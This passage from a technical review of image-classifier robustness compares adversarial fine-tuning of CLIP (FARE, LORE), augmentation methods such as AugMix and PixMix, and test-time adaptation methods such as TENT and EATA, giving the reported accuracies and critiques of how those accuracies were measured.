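Clean accuracy can also fall much further on unusual images than it does on average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, it fell from 62.6% to 26.1% with TeCoA and 25.4% with FARE, both trained at 2/255. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports a similar result for encoders trained on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255. Their clean accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 42.6% to 16.4% with TeCoA and 21.1% with FARE, and they classified only 11% to 12% of the attacked images correctly. FARE keeps embeddings stable for images like those in its training set, and ImageNet contains few images that resemble satellite photographs.

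Training takes two passes through ImageNet with ten attack steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, so an engineer can add robustness without repeating the original training.

### Limiting the change on clean images

FARE has no separate control for clean accuracy. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy drops sharply early in FARE training, especially at large budgets, and may not fully recover. Their method, LORE, minimises the FARE loss under an added condition on each clean image:

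$$\left\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2\le\rho\,\left\|\phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2$$

With LORE's usual setting of ρ = 0.1, a clean embedding may move by at most 32% of its original length. A small extra network enforces this limit by setting a penalty for each image, which increases if the embedding moves too far. The limit guarantees that no cosine changes by more than 2√ρ, or 0.63 when ρ = 0.1. That bound is too loose to guarantee much about the classifier's answers, so the argument for LORE depends on its experimental results.

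The next table is for the smaller ViT-B/32, so its figures aren't comparable with those for ViT-L/14. The other datasets and the type of attack are the same.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.8 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 52.9 | 19.3 | 54.1 | 26.7 |
| LORE (2/255) | 55.7 | 24.0 | 57.0 | 29.6 |
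| FARE (4/255) | 42.6 | 24.1 | 44.7 | 30.1 |
| LORE (4/255) | 50.1 | 32.6 | 50.2 | 35.0 |

LORE outperforms FARE on both measures, and its lead in clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget used in training. At a budget of 10/255, LORE's clean accuracy on the other datasets was 41.2%, compared with 28.0% for FARE.

However, the comparison isn't quite even. LORE updates the encoder five times for each batch of attacked images. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained FARE for the same number of epochs, so if FARE made the usual single update per batch, LORE had five times as many updates. They also found that LORE does better with several updates per batch than with one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra updates rather than from the limit on clean embeddings.

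Comparing the methods by training time partly avoids this problem. On four H100 GPUs, ViT-B/32 reached 20% adversarial accuracy at 2/255 on ImageNet in 68 minutes with LORE and 86 minutes with FARE. LORE reached 30% after 185 minutes, while FARE never reached 30%. But FARE was faster with a ConvNeXt encoder on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, reaching 35% in 40 minutes compared with 63 for LORE.

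FARE's early collapse resembles the failures that Ngnawé and colleagues found with fixed budgets, so raising the budget gradually might also help FARE. That would be a simpler fix than LORE's extra network.

### Methods from late 2025 and 2026

More recent methods change the text, the training images or the penalty. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides training with better image descriptions, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) builds its attacks from richer descriptions of each category. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) compares the new and original encoders on the same attacked image, whereas FARE compares the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image with the original encoder's embedding of the clean image.

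*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) replaces ImageNet with image-caption pairs from the web, which are closer to CLIP's original training data. Attacks on these noisy pairs can badly distort the embeddings, so the method also penalises embeddings for moving far from their original values. The penalty substantially improved clean accuracy.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average of 6.4% more adversarial accuracy than FARE in tests on ImageNet and 14 other datasets, using a 20-step PGD attack at 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues used a stronger attack and a larger perturbation budget. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* also tests at 1/255 but uses AutoAttack, so the two papers' scores don't show which of the 2026 methods is better.

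## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

Adversarial fine-tuning prepares a classifier for one kind of attack, but the images it receives in use may also contain other attacks, camera noise, fog or compression artefacts. Robustness carries over to only some of these. Adversarial training usually helps with noise and some kinds of blur, but it can lower accuracy on foggy images. Methods designed for corruptions can greatly improve accuracy on corrupted images and still leave a model with almost no adversarial robustness.

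### One training attack and five tests

The largest study of this question for adapted models is *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, by Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues. They adapted 40 pretrained models, with 5 to 90 million weights each, to six small datasets: Caltech-101, Aircraft, Flowers, Pets, Cars and a set of aerial photographs of land use. They tried two losses (standard adversarial training and TRADES) and three protocols (full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5, and linear probing for 50), for a total of 1,440 configurations.

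The researchers trained every configuration against the same attack, a ten-step APGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then tested each one on clean images, on common corruptions at severity 3, and against AutoAttack in three norms, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks look very different. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 budget of 75 lets an attacker change 75 values completely, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ1 length of about 2,361, far over the ℓ1 budget.

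After the long fine-tuning runs, configurations that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The rank correlation between pairs of tests averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.68 on Pets to 0.85 on Cars. Clean accuracy correlated most strongly with corruption accuracy and most weakly with accuracy under the ℓ1 attack.

These correlations are weaker evidence of carry-over than they seem. Averaged over all datasets and tests, accuracy ranged from 9% for the worst configuration to 66% for the best. A model that has barely learned the task does badly on every test, so a few failed runs are enough to produce a high correlation. The study also used adversarial training in every configuration, with no ordinary fine-tuning for comparison, so it can't show whether training against the ℓ∞ attack raised or lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

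The paper describes cycling through the perturbations from one image to the next, so each image seems to have faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. If so, the adversarial accuracies are higher than the standard test would give. The study was also unlikely to detect the losses on fog and contrast that other researchers have found, because it did not test fog and the training images already had random changes of brightness and contrast.

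### Which design choices helped?

The table gives each protocol's highest average accuracy over the six datasets and five tests, calculated from the paper's total scores.

| Protocol | Best ordinary starting model (%) | Best robust starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 66.0 | 55.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 24.2 | 25.8 |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 27.0 | 30.4 |

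Heuillet and colleagues' figures show that the best long run scored about 156% higher than the best short one. They write that it scored 61% higher, but 61% is how much lower the short run scored. They make the same mistake with linear probing, reporting a 53% gain when the best long run scored about 117% higher than the best probe.

The poor results after 5 epochs are consistent with Ngnawé and colleagues' finding that learning starts late when the attack budget is fixed. A robust starting model should help most in this situation, because its features already withstand the attack. Robust models took the top four places in the paper's ranking of short runs and the top eight in its ranking of linear probes. After long fine-tuning, the best robust model ranked ninth.

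But the ranking exaggerates their lead. It gives a configuration points for each other configuration it beats on each test, regardless of the margin. Among the linear probes, an EfficientNet with an average accuracy of 3% came ninth, ahead of a Swin-Base with 27%. The best robust model's average accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points higher than the best ordinary model's in the short runs, and 3.4 points higher in linear probing.

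TRADES did better than standard adversarial training overall, and all top ten configurations after long fine-tuning used it. With the best starting model, a ConvNeXt-Base pretrained on ImageNet-22K, it raised average accuracy from 53% to 66%, but with a robust ResNet-50 it lowered the average from 39% to 33%. TRADES includes a loss on clean images, and two of the five tests involve no attacker, so some of its advantage may come from those two tests.

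The paper also reports that robust models do better when the fine-tuning loss differs from the pretraining loss, as it did for the best robust configuration on five of the six datasets. But all the robust models were pretrained with standard adversarial training, so a different loss always meant TRADES, which did better anyway. If each loss were equally likely to win, five or more wins out of six would happen by chance about 11% of the time, not the paper's 4%.

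Convolutional networks did best on every dataset. The best convolutional network averaged 66%, the best hybrid of convolution and attention averaged 63%, and the best attention-based network averaged 60%. These models also differ in pretraining and many design details. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that even minor changes, such as using convolutions in place of the layer that first divides an image into patches, significantly affected robustness.

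Heuillet and colleagues recommend hybrids when the model must be small. Two small hybrids trained with TRADES ranked 18th and 23rd out of 80, but a third, MobileViT, ranked 76th, so it is better to choose a particular model than a type. To save time, the researchers suggest comparing candidates by linear probing with TRADES, because those scores best predicted the results of long fine-tuning.

### High and low frequencies

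Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compare adversarial training with ordinary training and offer an explanation for why adversarial training helps with some corruptions and not others. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the image, as the sky does from top to bottom, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, as in fine texture. Adding 20 brightness levels to every pixel changes the image at the lowest possible frequency, while raising and lowering alternate pixels changes it at the highest.

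To classify a corruption C, the researchers subtract the original image X from the corrupted one and measure how much of the difference remains after a filter H removes all but the highest frequencies:

$$\text{high-frequency share}=\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

A large share of the change that noise makes to an image is at high frequencies, because noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while natural images are mostly low-frequency. Many kinds of blur also have a large high-frequency share because they remove fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

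The table gives accuracy in percent for four CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over the five severities. The second network was trained on images with added Gaussian noise.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
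| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 points on shot noise and 23 on glass blur, but lowered it by 17 on fog. It also lowered accuracy by 5 points on contrast, but this loss is smaller than the 9-point loss on clean images and may reflect a generally less accurate model. Training on noise gives clearer evidence that gaining robustness to one perturbation can reduce robustness to another, because it lowered accuracy by 25 points on contrast but by less than 3 on clean images.

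Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the score. It raised average corruption accuracy by almost 4 points, but it also raised mean corruption error to 108% of the ordinary network's. Mean corruption error here divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error instead of AlexNet's, so errors on corruptions that the ordinary network handles well count for more. On brightness, for example, the error rose from 5% to 13%, or about 2.6 times.

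Yin and colleagues tested their explanation by adding one wave pattern at a time to the images. The ordinary network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with noise made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. Filtering out high frequencies before the images reached the network had a similar effect to both methods, improving robustness to noise and blur but reducing it to fog and low contrast. These results suggest that the two methods lead a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on gradual changes, which fog and low contrast disturb.

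It also suggests why clean accuracy falls. High-frequency detail is useful. An ImageNet model given only the high frequencies was still more than 50% accurate, although people can hardly see anything in such images. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise reports that removing high-frequency features from a model considerably reduces its clean accuracy.

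Frequency isn't the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise didn't help with fog. When the researchers trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies hold most of the information in a natural image.

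Removing high frequencies does not stop an attacker either, because the attacker can change whichever frequencies the network still relies on. Attacks on the ordinary network had more high-frequency content than natural images, but attacks on the adversarially trained network had about the same mix of frequencies as natural images.

### Smaller attack budgets

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that earlier work underestimated adversarial training because it used models trained to resist attacks, with perturbation budgets too large for corruptions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several budgets. Ordinary training gave a corruption accuracy of about 74.6%. A budget of 8/255 lowered this slightly to 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255 raised it to 82.7% while reducing clean accuracy only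 from 95.1% to 93.3%.

Their explanation is that a larger budget lowers clean accuracy more, and corruption accuracy falls with it. This fits the SAFT experiments in the last section, where corruption accuracy fell roughly in line with clean accuracy. The explanation doesn't fit every result, since adversarial training raised average corruption accuracy in the tests by Yin and colleagues, who used a larger network.

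Training with a small budget also takes much less computation. At 1/255, a single-step attack works about as well as a multi-step one, so training needs only about twice the usual computation.

It is surprising that training on such small attacks helps against corruptions at all, since the best ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.1 and typical corruptions are about ten times as large. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the nearest error further away also moves errors away in most other directions, as Ford and colleagues had found for Gaussian noise. Robustness to attack extends much less far beyond the training budget, so the best model for corruptions won't be the best one against a strong attacker.

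Unlike adversarial training, training on noise can make a network overfit to one noise strength. When every training image had noise of the same strength, the network did best at about that strength and worse with more or less noise. Adding noise to only half of the images raised CIFAR-10 corruption accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%. Both scores are inflated because the test corruptions include Gaussian noise.

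The gains from small attacks were much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, where the best ℓ2 budget raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on fog and contrast still fell, even though the average for each of the four groups of corruptions rose. All these networks were trained from scratch or on the original task, so nobody has shown that a budget of 1/255 would give the same benefit when adapting a pretrained model to new categories.

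### Fine-tuning on blur or noise

A more direct approach is to fine-tune on the expected corruption. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, tried this with a ViT-Base that could already classify ImageNet images. They call the method adversarial fine-tuning, but it involves no attacker. They applied Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three strengths to 10,000 photographs, fine-tuned a separate model on each of the six resulting sets, and tested the models on 1,000 new images.

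Accuracy on blurred images rose from 64.9% to 72.5% after fine-tuning on the weakest blur and to 75.3% after fine-tuning on the strongest. Fine-tuning on noise also improved accuracy on noisy images. But neither kind of fine-tuning helped much with the other corruption, and accuracy on clean images barely changed for any of the models. With 1,000 test images, the standard error is more than one percentage point, so these results don't rule out small gains or losses.

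Gao and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to frequency, describing blur as a low-frequency corruption and noise as a high-frequency one. Yin and colleagues classify blur as high-frequency because it removes high-frequency detail. On their account, training on noise should help with blur. It raised their network's accuracy on glass blur by 24 points but lowered its accuracy on motion blur by almost 4. Frequency alone therefore doesn't predict which gains will transfer. The amount of training may also matter, since Gao and colleagues fine-tuned for at most ten passes through a small set of images.

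After fine-tuning, the correct category became the leading answer at an earlier layer, particularly for blurred images. But a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, showed that the features of a photograph and its blurred copy were about as similar as before. Fine-tuning seems to have improved how the model uses its existing features without changing them much, which might explain why the improvement was so specific.

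### AugMix

AugMix takes the opposite approach and trains on a wide variety of changes, none of which is a test corruption. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start with simple operations such as rotating an image or reducing its number of colour levels. They leave out any that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast and brightness. Each training image then goes through four steps:

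1. Make three altered copies, each with a random chain of one to three operations.
2. Blend the copies with random weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original image, using a random weight m.
4. Repeat the process to make a second mixed image.

The mixed image is

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

If m is 0.4 and the other weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40% of the mixture and the copies make up 30%, 18% and 12%. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable, and blending in the original limits the damage.

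The loss has two parts. The first is the usual loss on the original image, and the second penalises the model for giving different predictions for the original and the two mixtures. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the three sets of predicted probabilities and M is their average, the loss is

$$L(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\left(KL[p_0\|M]+KL[p_1\|M]+KL[p_2\|M]\right)$$

This resembles TRADES, but with random changes in place of an attack.

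The table gives averages over four CIFAR-10 networks, converted from the paper's error rates.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Adversarial | 82.7 | 72.8 |
| AugMix | 94.9 | 87.5 |

AugMix improved corruption accuracy by 16.5 points without lowering clean accuracy. Most of the gain came from varying the augmentations. In one network, random chains of augmentations alone reduced the error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing the chains reduced it further to 13.1%, and adding the second part of the loss brought it to 11.2%. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4% and the mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%. It also improved the scores for fog and contrast, which adversarial training and training with noise tend to lower.

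Adversarial training with small perturbations can improve corruption robustness when added to AugMix. Kireev and colleagues developed a version that perturbs the network's internal features as well as its input. Adding it to AugMix with the full loss raised CIFAR-10 corruption accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. On ImageNet-100, it raised corruption accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

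### PixMix

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training images with pictures from a collection of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are computer-made patterns that strongly activate parts of a network. Half of the time, it first applies a standard operation to the training image. It then runs up to four rounds of mixing, and in each round adds or multiplies in either one of these pictures or an altered copy of the training image. The label stays the same, so the network has to recognise a bird even when a fractal is mixed into the image.

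They compared PixMix with other augmentation methods, including Cutout, which hides a square of the image, and Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. The CIFAR-10 attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 2/255. The accuracies are converted from error rates. The last column uses the 10 dissimilar corruptions of Mintun and colleagues.

| Training | CIFAR-10, corruption (%) | CIFAR-10, adversarial (%) | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, 10 dissimilar corruptions (%) |
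|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.6 | 8.7 | 76.1 | 39.0 |
| Cutout | 74.1 | 4.0 | 77.4 | 39.8 |
| Mixup | 79.0 | 6.7 | 77.3 | 45.0 |
| AutoAugment | 77.8 | 4.9 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
| AugMix | 87.6 | 13.2 | 77.2 | 43.5 |
| PixMix | 90.5 | 17.9 | 77.4 | 55.7 |

Mixup and AutoAugment raised corruption accuracy and lowered adversarial accuracy, while AugMix and PixMix raised both. The comparison probably understates how well AugMix performs, because the researchers left out the second part of its loss to save memory.

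PixMix's 12-point lead over AugMix on the dissimilar corruptions may not be entirely due to general robustness. Those corruptions include sparkles and concentric waves, which may look rather like the fractals that PixMix mixes into its training images.

The gains against attacks are too small to serve as a defence. At a budget of 2/255, the PixMix network still misclassified 82% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, and a stronger attack might have raised that figure. On ImageNet, attacks with the same budget reduced accuracy to zero for every method that Hendrycks and colleagues tested.

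## Does adapting on the test images themselves cost clean accuracy?

Test-time adaptation keeps changing the model during use, on the unlabelled images it receives, whereas the protocols in earlier sections finish changing it beforehand. This can raise accuracy on heavily corrupted images by more than 20 points. Clean accuracy seems to fall by about a point or less when batches are large enough and adaptation starts from a fresh copy of the model, but it can fall by more than 20 points after a long run of adaptation on corrupted images.

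### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean μ from each feature and divides by a standard deviation σ. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

μ and σ ordinarily come from the training images, and corruption can make them wrong for the test images. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and fog changes these to 6 and 2. An owl image that scored 14 in clear air, one standard deviation above the mean, now scores 8. Before applying γ and β, the layer normalizes this 8 to −0.5 if it uses the training statistics, or to +1, the same as in clear air, if it uses statistics from a batch of foggy images.

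Small batches give unreliable statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mix the training statistics (s) with those of the test batch (t):

$$\bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t\qquad\bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

The test batch's weight is w = n/(N + n), where n is the number of test images and N sets how much the training statistics count. With N = 16 and a batch of 8 images, w is one third.

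On ImageNet-C, re-estimation raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%, or to 48.6% with only eight images at a time. It also raised the accuracy of a model trained with AugMix from 48.3% to 59.8%. But the images in a batch need to share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, accuracy rose only from 38.9% to 39.1%.

### TENT

TENT adds a learning step. It measures how uncertain the model is by the entropy of its predicted probabilities:

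$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

If the model gives two species probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.67, and if it gives them 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often correct and because corruption tends to raise entropy.

For each batch, TENT does the following:

1. Compute μ and σ from the batch, ignoring the training statistics.
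2. Predict a category for each image.
3. Change every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the batch's average entropy.
4. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

On ImageNet-C, TENT reached an accuracy of 56.0%, compared with 50.1% for re-estimating the statistics alone.

Minimizing entropy is risky because entropy measures confidence, not correctness. A model that put every image in the same category with complete certainty would have zero entropy. TENT reduces this risk by changing only a few parameters, which all the images in a batch share. When Wang and colleagues let TENT update every weight, it never did better than the unadapted model.

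### EATA

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* that learning from very uncertain predictions could make TENT worse. Before each update, their method, EATA, drops any image whose entropy exceeds 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of categories, and gives more weight to the most confident of the rest. With 10 categories, the limit is 0.92, compared with a maximum possible entropy of 2.30. EATA also drops images whose predictions closely resemble the average of earlier ones, since they would add little.

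It then minimises the weighted entropy plus a penalty for forgetting:

$$S(x)\,H(x)+\lambda\sum_i\omega_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^0\right)^2$$

S(x) is an image's weight, which is zero if EATA has dropped it. The θ's are the scales and shifts, θ⁰ their original values, and λ the strength of the penalty. The importance ωᵢ is the average squared gradient of the loss on a sample of ordinary images, using the original model's predictions as labels. Changing a parameter therefore adds a larger penalty the more that parameter matters for clean images.

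At the highest severity of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 2.2% without adaptation, 28.4% with TENT and 35.0% with EATA. But EATA's penalty needs a sample of clean images, which a deployed system may not have. *RDumb* (2023) criticises EATA's official code for using clean ImageNet validation images, since the method isn't supposed to have access to the training distribution.

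### Seventy-five conditions on CIFAR-10-C

An August 2026 study, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared the three methods on every corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. It used an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and batches of 200 images, and started each of the 75 conditions with a fresh copy of the model. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

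| Severity | No adaptation | Re-estimated statistics | TENT | EATA (reimplemented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 |

The average gains were 12.2 points for re-estimation, 13.3 for TENT and 12.3 for EATA. They were largest on noise, at 26 to 28 points, and smallest on weather effects, at about 5. The study leaves the ranking of the methods open because their confidence intervals overlap, but those intervals mostly reflect differences between conditions, and all three methods were tested under the same conditions. TENT's average lead over EATA was 1.04 points and the average absolute difference between them was 1.08, so EATA can rarely have led by much.

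These results are weak evidence about the original EATA, however. The study reimplemented it with a similarity limit of 0.05 and a penalty strength of 2,000, the values Niu and colleagues used for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.4 and 1. Similarity is the cosine between an image's predicted probabilities and the average prediction. If that average gives 10 categories equal probability, the cosine is at least 1/√10, or 0.32, so a limit of 0.05 rejects every image. With 1,000 categories the minimum is 0.03, so confident predictions can pass. This probably explains why the reimplemented EATA differed from plain re-estimation by only 0.09 points on average.

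The reimplementation also estimated its forgetting penalty on 4,000 clean images from the CIFAR-10 test set, which is also the source of CIFAR-10-C. Using their own settings and a smaller network, Niu and colleagues got 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with EATA, 79.8% with TENT and 71.6% without adaptation.

Gains on convolutional networks don't always carry over to vision transformers. Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which has no batch statistics to re-estimate, though TENT can still update the scales and shifts. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, measured 61.6% accuracy for an unadapted ViT-Base, 61.2% with TENT and 61.6% with EATA. PEA, a newer method that aligns features without gradients, reached 75.7%, but it also raised the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10% to 18%.

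### When the incoming images are already clean

Re-estimation and EATA each did worse than no adaptation in seven of the 75 conditions, and TENT did worse in six. All three did worse on brightness at severities 1 to 3 and on fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Re-estimation and EATA also did worse on fog at severity 2. The unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate on these images, so there was little to correct.

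The study didn't test uncorrupted images, but images with the mildest brightness change are close to clean. On those images, re-estimation lost 0.79 points, EATA 0.89 and TENT 1.14. One likely reason is that a batch of 200 images gives a noisier estimate of the statistics than the whole training set. Schneider and colleagues also found that re-estimation never helped on clean ImageNet photographs and matched the unadapted model only with large batches.

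The loss may not appear on every dataset. On ImageNet-C's mildest brightness change, Niu and colleagues measured 74.0% accuracy without adaptation, 74.6% with re-estimation, 74.4% with TENT and 74.3% with EATA. Wang and colleagues also report that TENT didn't increase the error on original ImageNet images.

If these losses are typical, adaptation is worthwhile even when corruption is rare. If TENT gains 24.9 points on severely corrupted batches and loses 1.14 on the others, it raises overall accuracy when more than about 4% of batches are severely corrupted. This assumes that every batch is large and starts from a model that is working well. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) report in *AcTTA* that, with batches of four, TENT's accuracy on severely corrupted CIFAR-100-C images was 42.7%, compared with 53.3% for the unadapted model.

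### Forgetting after long adaptation

TENT's changes accumulate, so a model that adapts to corrupted images for a long time may get worse at clean ones. This resembles the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning can cause, but it happens while the model is in use. Kim and colleagues tested for this effect by running a network through the 15 CIFAR-100-C corruptions at severity 5 without resetting it, and measuring its accuracy on clean images after each one. Their method, AcTTA, adjusts the network's activation functions, which control how strongly each feature passes to the next layer.

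| Corruptions so far | Re-estimated statistics, clean accuracy (%) | TENT, clean accuracy (%) | AcTTA, clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 74.0 |
| 10 | 72.5 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 51.6 | 71.7 |

TENT lost almost 22 points of clean accuracy. Re-estimation lost none because it computes new statistics from each batch and accumulates no learned changes.

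TENT eventually got worse on corrupted images too. On the last corruption, JPEG compression, its accuracy was 42.7%, versus 57.6% for the unadapted model. Its average over all 15 corruptions doesn't show this decline, because it was still almost 6 points higher than the unadapted model's.

Niu and colleagues found a more severe failure on ImageNet-C. After three corruption types without a reset, TENT's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly, eventually to 0%, while EATA's clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. The August 2026 study found no collapse over 256 batches, and TENT gained 2 points when Gaussian noise returned. But that stream was much shorter than the three ImageNet-C corruptions, which amount to about 2,300 batches, and it used CIFAR-10, which has far fewer categories to confuse. The study also measured accuracy only on corrupted images, so it would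 not have shown a loss on clean ones.

An engineer can undo the forgetting by storing the original scales and shifts and restoring them periodically. But each reset also discards what the model has learned about the current conditions, so the timing matters.

### Delay

Adapting on the test images takes extra computing time. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed a ResNet-50 on an RTX 4080 graphics card with batches of 64 images. The unadapted model took 38.7 milliseconds per batch, compared with 41.1 for re-estimation and 97.1 for TENT. EATA without its forgetting penalty took 97.7, even though it learns from fewer images than TENT. Niu and colleagues explain that common software still computes gradients for the whole batch.

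TENT spends most of its extra time updating the model after each prediction, and the model can't accept the next batch until the update finishes. Sreeram and colleagues simulated a stream in which a batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds and the system loses any batch it can't process in time. The table averages the results over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5, and its last column counts lost images as errors.

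| Method | Accuracy with unlimited time (%) | Batches processed (%) | Accuracy with lost batches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2 | 100.0 | 18.2 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.7 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
| TENT | 42.9 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
| EATA without the penalty | 48.4 | 41.0 | 18.7 |

TENT goes from a gain of almost 25 points to a small loss. The loss would be much larger on clean images. An unadapted ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76%, so even if TENT kept that accuracy on the images it processed, it would classify only 31% of the whole stream correctly. If a batch arrived every 113 milliseconds, TENT would have time to finish each update and would lose nothing.

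Switching adaptation off to save time can also lower accuracy. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of extra computation and then froze the model, TENT's accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories. They attribute this to normalisation statistics gathered from too few batches. An engineer who stops adapting should therefore probably restore the original statistics as well as the original scales and shifts.

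### Attacks through other people's images

An ordinary classifier's answer depends only on its weights and the input image. With re-estimated statistics, it also depends on the other images in the batch, as *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) points out. Someone who submits images to a shared system can therefore influence other users' answers without altering those users' images. Under TENT or EATA, harmful images can also change the scales and shifts, so the damage may last into later batches. The system has no labels to check whether an update was a mistake.

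*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports that targeted attacks controlling 5% of a batch succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C. The practical risk depends on what the attacker knows. *MedBN* (2024), which looks for adaptation methods that resist such attacks, mainly considers an attacker who knows the model, the defence, the whole batch and its labels. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies more realistic conditions, in which attackers and ordinary users query the same model.

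Adversarial accuracy doesn't count these errors, because it covers only attacks that alter the image being classified. The comparisons above measured only clean and corruption accuracy, so they don't show whether re-estimation, TENT or EATA raises adversarial accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that test-time adaptation could help against attacks, but they didn't test this.

A standard attack could also overestimate the adapted model's robustness. If an evaluator builds the altered images against the original weights, the images may fail only because the model has since changed. TENT makes predictions more confident, which can weaken a PGD attack that uses cross-entropy. A fair test would let the attacker account for the adaptation.

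## What do robustness scores show about safety?

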